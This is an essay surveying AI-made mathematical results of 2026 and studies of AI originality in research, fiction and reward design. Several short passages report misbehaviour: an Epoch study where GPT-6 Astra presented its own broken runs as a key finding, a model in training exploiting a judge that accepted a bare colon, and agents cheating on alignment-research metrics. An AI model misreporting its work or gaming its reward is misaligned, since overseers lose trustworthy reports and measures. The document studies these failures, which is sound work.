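The first term is there because an expert who wasn't given a hint could try every possible one. There are about a thousand possible ten-bit hints and about a billion possible 30-bit hints.

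Gowers proposes three hints for the unit distance problem: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin supplied the third. The first hint would provide only one bit of information if proof and disproof were equally likely, but more than four bits to an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it.

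Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for a celebrated human proof about a related problem, the number of distinct distances between points. Gowers admits that this is speculation, and the guess was made after seeing the answer, when every step looks easier. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Tsimerman had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea intimidating because there are so many ways to set up the construction and most attempts of this kind fail. Tsimerman thinks AI may have an edge because it can keep working on such difficult problems without being overwhelmed.

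Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove it, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of their theory. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier and told them to look for one. Nobody can test that now, and Tsimerman's failed attempt counts slightly against it. But if Wood is right, the main obstacle was that few experts had decided to look for a counterexample.

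The model made that decision itself. Arul Shankar read its written reasoning and found that most of it was an attempt to refute the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It suggested that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

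In Boden's terms, the disproof is mainly combinational, since it joins existing number theory to a question in geometry. Its most original step was to change which quantity stays fixed and which grows. Shankar notes that this switch is familiar in some parts of number theory, though letting the degree grow is much less common. The model also made the argument harder than necessary by using many primes, and Sawin later saw that one was enough. Bloom thinks geometers can learn something from the result, but less than they would have from a proof of the conjecture, because the disproof provides no powerful new geometric tools.

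Wood points out that one success is little evidence of how often a model fails. A project called First Proof provides better evidence, because it uses research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes its second round, which gave ten such problems to four AI systems publicly available in May. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

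### From counterexamples to proofs

By August, sceptics had a reasonable account of these successes. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and argues that none had required an extensive new theory. That month, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem (Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

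In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point, and OpenAI proved that it can. The announcement led to a dispute over credit, because the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof. In November they announced a stronger result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

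On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Williams counts 706 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Some of these results contradicted what experts expected. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps. Engineers often use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. The mathematician David Harvey explains in a note on the new algorithm that most researchers had believed $n \log n$ was the best possible for multiplication.

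Decades of work had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices to about $n^{2.37}$, and many researchers expected the exponent to eventually reach 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI found a method in October that reached $n^{2.25}$, and proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent. For very large matrices, doubling the size therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the older methods and 4 if the exponent were 2.

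The November result is stronger evidence against the sceptics' account. A search may find a faster algorithm by chance, as it may find a counterexample, and a person can then check that it works. But a proof that no faster algorithm exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number $x$ above 1 is prime with probability $1/\ln x$. The hypothesis holds that the actual number of primes up to $n$ differs from the number this rule predicts by little more than $\sqrt{n}$.

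The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that certain points, the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. A weaker version was proved first. One of the October proofs showed that none of these points is more than 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to $n$ to roughly $n^{7/8}$. For $n = 10^{24}$, that is about $10^{21}$, compared with $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs.

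On 20 November, Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, rather than a paper, because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof with several independent checking programs. They also confirmed that the code proves the usual statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one with altered definitions.

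Few people had expected this so soon. Days earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had put the likely date at 2035, and Tao had suggested 2050, as Häggström recalls. Someone replied that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought, but that can be said of any solved problem. It counts against the solver only if there is a separate measure of difficulty, such as Gowers's hints.

The ideas are harder to judge than the proof's correctness. The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at each solution. The function can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions is limited. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a setting where a substitute might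 exist, and that Claude then moved well ahead of him. Claude proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of transformations whose length grows with the size of the numbers.

Torres reports the first impressions of two outside experts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao sees in it much of the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. This suggests that the proof combines ideas on a scale that no person could easily manage. In March, Tao had said that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to contain a new connection, but it may take a long time to find out whether it also contains a new type of mathematics.

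Mathematicians have begun working to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What produced the proofs

People took part in these discoveries to very different degrees:

| Result | What people did | Who or what checked it |
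|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Chose the problem, then improved the presentation | Mathematicians who read the proof |
| October release | Chose the problems, and mostly gave the model one prompt | Lean for some results, readers for others |
| Riemann hypothesis | Chose the problem and guided the model repeatedly over months | Lean |

We know least about how the models were trained. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance disproof as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it a special program for searching through proof strategies. The disproof came from a test of the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. But a general-purpose model may still have been trained on a great deal of mathematics, including during RLVR. The companies keep the details secret, so outsiders can't tell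 whether they also used multi-token training or rewards for variety. The discoveries are therefore strong evidence of what current training can achieve, but weaker evidence that simple rewards and next-token prediction are enough.

Pretraining almost certainly supplied the mathematics that these discoveries built on. The tools in the unit distance disproof were already published, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's reasoning shows signs of specific papers from 2001 and 2021. Tao makes the more general point that mathematicians spent centuries reworking first proofs into clear general theories, which are now the models' training data.

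Training with rewards probably made each step more reliable, which helped the models sustain long arguments and keep them accurate. This is an inference from experiments on smaller models. To test it, researchers would need to give the same open problems to a model before and after reinforcement learning.

Teams of agents weren't essential in the first case, since Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics of the disproof in one go. It is harder to tell whether the October results needed them, because a single prompt can start many agents.

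Lean wasn't essential to the disproof either, because experts could read the argument themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean was the only practical way to establish that the proof was correct. By Aaronson's count, no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction so far, while several without one have. But the certificate applies only to the code. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it, so Lean never checked the written argument.

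People chose every one of these problems. Erdős had offered $500 for the unit distance problem, and a month before the disproof Bloom had put it on a list of his ten best. A model given such a list can skip much of the work of judging which problems are worth solving.

### Must a proof give understanding?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should establish that a statement is true and also be something mathematicians can understand, share and use to learn why it is true. By that standard, 17 million lines of code that nobody can follow are not yet a proof in the full sense.

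Tao had reached a similar view in August, before the Riemann result. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. People used to treat the first stage as a sign of the rest, because anyone who could find a hard proof could usually explain it too, but AI has made that inference unreliable. Tao recommends treating a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

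He adds that a proof can be too polished. Human authors apologize or write an unusually careful lemma where they struggled, which shows readers where the difficulty lies. AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly.

This objection concerns a proof's value to people, not the truth of the theorem. But it matters for creativity, which requires value as well as novelty, and for open-endedness, which requires an observer who can learn. The unit distance disproof easily meets these requirements. Within weeks, mathematicians had shortened it, generalised it and improved its exponent. The Riemann proof meets them if the observer is a computer that can use its parts in later proofs, but not yet if the observer is a human mathematician. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas.

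A separate question is whose creativity a discovery displays. Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* distinguishes a creative result from a creative way of reaching it. Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A computer can get the same 5,050 without any insight by adding them one by one. Duede argues that AI may lead to more creative proofs while people contribute less mathematical creativity to them. The October release fits this argument well, since a single prompt takes little mathematical skill, but the Riemann proof fits less well because Alpöge used his knowledge of number theory to steer the search.

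In the unit distance case, the model tried many ideas, but it also had to pick out a promising one and develop it. Nobody could have found the construction by checking every arrangement of points, because there are infinitely many. So the comparison with adding numbers one by one doesn't suit the models themselves, at least here.

### Doubts that survive

These discoveries show that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat or average what people have written. They also show that models can produce new results even where experts do not already suspect the answer. In geometry and in the theory of algorithms, the models overturned what most specialists believed.

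The August argument that AI finds counterexamples and reuses known tools, but doesn't prove deep positive statements, no longer holds either. The other part of that argument, that AI hasn't built a substantial new theory, may still be true. The standard in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* is a new conceptual framework, meaning a set of ideas that shows which objects are central to a question and helps people understand them. The Riemann proof may contain one, but somebody would still have to find it in the code and state it so that others can use it, which is a large part of building a theory.

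AI falls short more clearly at posing problems. Daniel Litt says that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while AI systems have had most success working through whole lists of other people's questions. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions, formulating definitions and building theories before long. He may be right, since forecasts that AI would stall have done badly in 2026. But training for these tasks would need a different reward, because programs can check whether a proof is valid but not yet whether a question was worth asking.

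## How original are models where results cannot be checked automatically?

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unfamiliar. No such program exists for a research proposal, a short story or the choice of a question to study. To reward good work in these areas, developers have to rely on people, written criteria or other models. All of these can fail to recognise a good idea, and training on their scores teaches the model the same mistakes.

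Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good conventional ideas but only 30% of good unusual ones. If a model produces equally many of each, the conventional ideas earn three times as many rewards, and each round of training pushes the model further towards convention. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes because, as with the chess players, a vote can't remove errors that everyone shares. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect shared errors in automated AI safety research, because research agents share parameters and training data, and the people checking them share biases too.

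### Ideas that looked new

In 2024, language models seemed to do well when their results couldn't be checked automatically. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 49 researchers' proposals for projects on language models with an AI agent's proposals on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the agent's ideas more novel, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct.

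In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source can easily miss it, so they may give a document a high novelty rating partly because they haven't read the work it copies.

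*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas worked. 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results blind. Scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, which eliminated the AI's lead. The models in these studies are now far behind the best, but the finding that experts misjudge untested ideas doesn't depend on the model.

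Passing peer review isn't much better as evidence. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

### Research tasks in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token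 budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a serious handicap for invention, because a model that can't identify why another draft is better has no basis for revising its own.

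Political science shows a similar split between carrying out research and choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader, more favourable analyses, which conclude that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline.

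### Choosing between proposals

A researcher also has to decide which ideas deserve months of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

The experts found this hard too. Before the discussions, two experts preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among revised judgements in which the expert felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time.

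Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, the highest score of any model. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable.

Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. That implies that it matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Training models to follow instructions could plausibly cause this focus on the question. It is useful in an assistant, but good researchers sometimes replace the question with a better one.

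Strong general ability didn't guarantee good judgement. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

However, *TASTE* may underestimate both the experts and the models. Each expert had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the paper's forum version objected that neither group had the resources to form a considered opinion.

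### Research with a score

Models do far better when somebody has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. The score came from three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

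For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had no chance to optimise for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

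Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if both sides' ideas came from the same bell curve of quality, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four human ideas only about one. The study is good evidence that agents can search effectively, but it can't show that their typical idea is better than a person's.

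Nor were most of the methods very original. For sycophancy, 98% of them had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could use a method only if another model judged it novel enough:

| Novelty score of the best method | Human ideas | Ordinary agents | Agents with a novelty requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
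| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

By this measure, the human ideas were no more novel than the agents' usual ones, and the agents could produce more unusual methods when asked. In a separate simulated audit, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Agents can also get stuck on one approach for reasons that have little to do with training. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and calls the regions where they got stuck "idea basins". The paper's method periodically splits the agent into several copies that keep the accumulated files but start with an empty conversation, then continues from the highest-scoring copy. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this raised the normalised average score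 by 66% over a single run, and by 44% over the best of several independent runs, for the same amount of computation. But the method needs a reliable score to choose which copy to continue.

Even with a reliable score to guide them, models don't always match human ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models could measure their progress and ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, yet their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. A single, successful human idea is a high standard for comparison, but the result still counts against the view that models lack only a way to check their work.

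### Fiction in fifty styles

Fiction has no benchmark score to optimise, and readers disagree about its quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading creative writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. In blind comparisons, 159 readers, some of them trained writers, chose between a human passage and an AI passage. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

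When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human. Ordinary readers had no such clear preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the trained readers favoured the AI, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

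The further training used ordinary next-token prediction, so that objective can't have made the earlier prose poor. The training that turned a base model into an assistant probably gave it a bland default style, which training on a few books was enough to undo. Such a style may survive because ordinary readers were indifferent, so a reward based on their choices would do little to correct it.

However, the study tested imitation. A passage that readers take for a famous author's work may be excellent without being original, and a 450-word passage is too short to invent a plot in. The study shows that models can write prose that experts admire, but not whether they would develop a style of their own that anyone wanted to read.

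### Rewards without an answer key

Developers have nevertheless tried to extend reinforcement learning to work of this kind. One method is to split a vague judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the results in a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. If a story's rubric gives a weight of 3 to a consistent narrator, 3 to an ending that follows from earlier events and 1 to fresh imagery, a story that meets only the first two earns 6/7, or 0.86. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubric rewards improved medical answers by up to about 30% compared with asking a judge for a single overall rating.

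A rubric can only reward qualities its author thought of. A story that succeeds in an unforeseen way gets no credit for it, and may lose marks if it breaks a rule for good reason. Rubrics therefore suit exploratory creativity, in Boden's sense, better than transformative creativity.

Model judges can also be easy to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that several judges would often accept an answer that was only a colon, or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". They discovered the problem when a model in training began to produce little else. Better judges fix crude tricks like these, but the Epoch result suggests a subtler problem. If a model prefers its own output to better human work, using it as the judge will teach other models to write as it does. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that its automated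 reviewer of research papers can't be trusted on its own.

A third approach uses checking where it is possible and preference for the rest. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank a group of answers first by whether the final answer is correct and then by a preference model's opinion of the reasoning. The answer in place $\rho$ out of $G$ receives a relative score of

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G-1}.$$

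Consider six answers, listed here in the order that the preference model puts them:

| Final answer | Score by preference alone | Score with correctness first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Correct | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Correct | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Correct | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The method no longer reinforces the persuasive wrong answer at the top. On medical questions, it brought a model with 7 billion parameters to an average accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 62.7% when Pronesti and colleagues rewarded only format and correctness. The gain is modest, and it depends on having a final answer to check. When every answer in a group is wrong, the formula still gives a score of 2 to whichever one the preference model ranks highest, which may reward partial progress or merely a convincing mistake.

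### Creative products and creative agents

In all these studies, people set the task. Researchers chose which faults the safety agents should fix and how to measure them, and the novelists' books determined which styles ChatGPT should learn. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two accounts of creativity. On a functionalist account, creativity depends only on whether the product is new, valuable and surprising. On an ontological account, it also depends on how the product came about, including the maker's motives, how they judged and revised their attempts, and their exchange with the society around them. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that AI agents meet the first standard, except in its most demanding form, but lack key parts of the second.

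A creative step doesn't always lead to a creative product. In one example, a chef invents a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew. Routine steps can also combine to produce something surprising.

Someone who wants a safer model or a better proof needs only creative products. The second standard matters when people want a system to decide for itself what is worth making. Some of its requirements, such as having a motive of one's own, may be impossible to test. But judging and revising one's attempts can be observed, and the models in the Epoch and TASTE studies did it badly.

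### Objectives, data or evaluation?

If a shortage of data were the main problem, more examples of good judgement should help. Baig and colleagues tested this by adding experts' preferences to the prompt. It improved some models but not others, and the models often picked up crude patterns from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. But examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training, and the fiction study shows that a small amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference. Useful data on research judgement may also be scarce, since scientists publish their successes and seldom explain why they dropped an idea.

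The objective explains some of the habits, such as favouring proposals that answer the question directly. Changing the objective is relatively easy, as the novelty requirement showed, but it is harder to tell which unusual ideas are good, and evaluation looks like the main weakness. Models can't learn a distinction from rewards if the people or models supplying them fail to make it, and experts who read the same proposals agreed hardly more often than chance until they had discussed them. Relying on a narrow measure is also risky, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which metrics often failed to capture the aim of the research, and models sometimes cheated to raise their scores.

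Testing whether an idea works would give a better reward than anyone's first impression of it, but it takes a lot of work. The researchers who carried out 43 ideas spent more than 4,300 hours on them. At that rate, 10,000 training examples would take a million hours. Agents can run experiments much faster, as the safety researchers' half-hour trials show, but only on ideas whose value becomes apparent that quickly.
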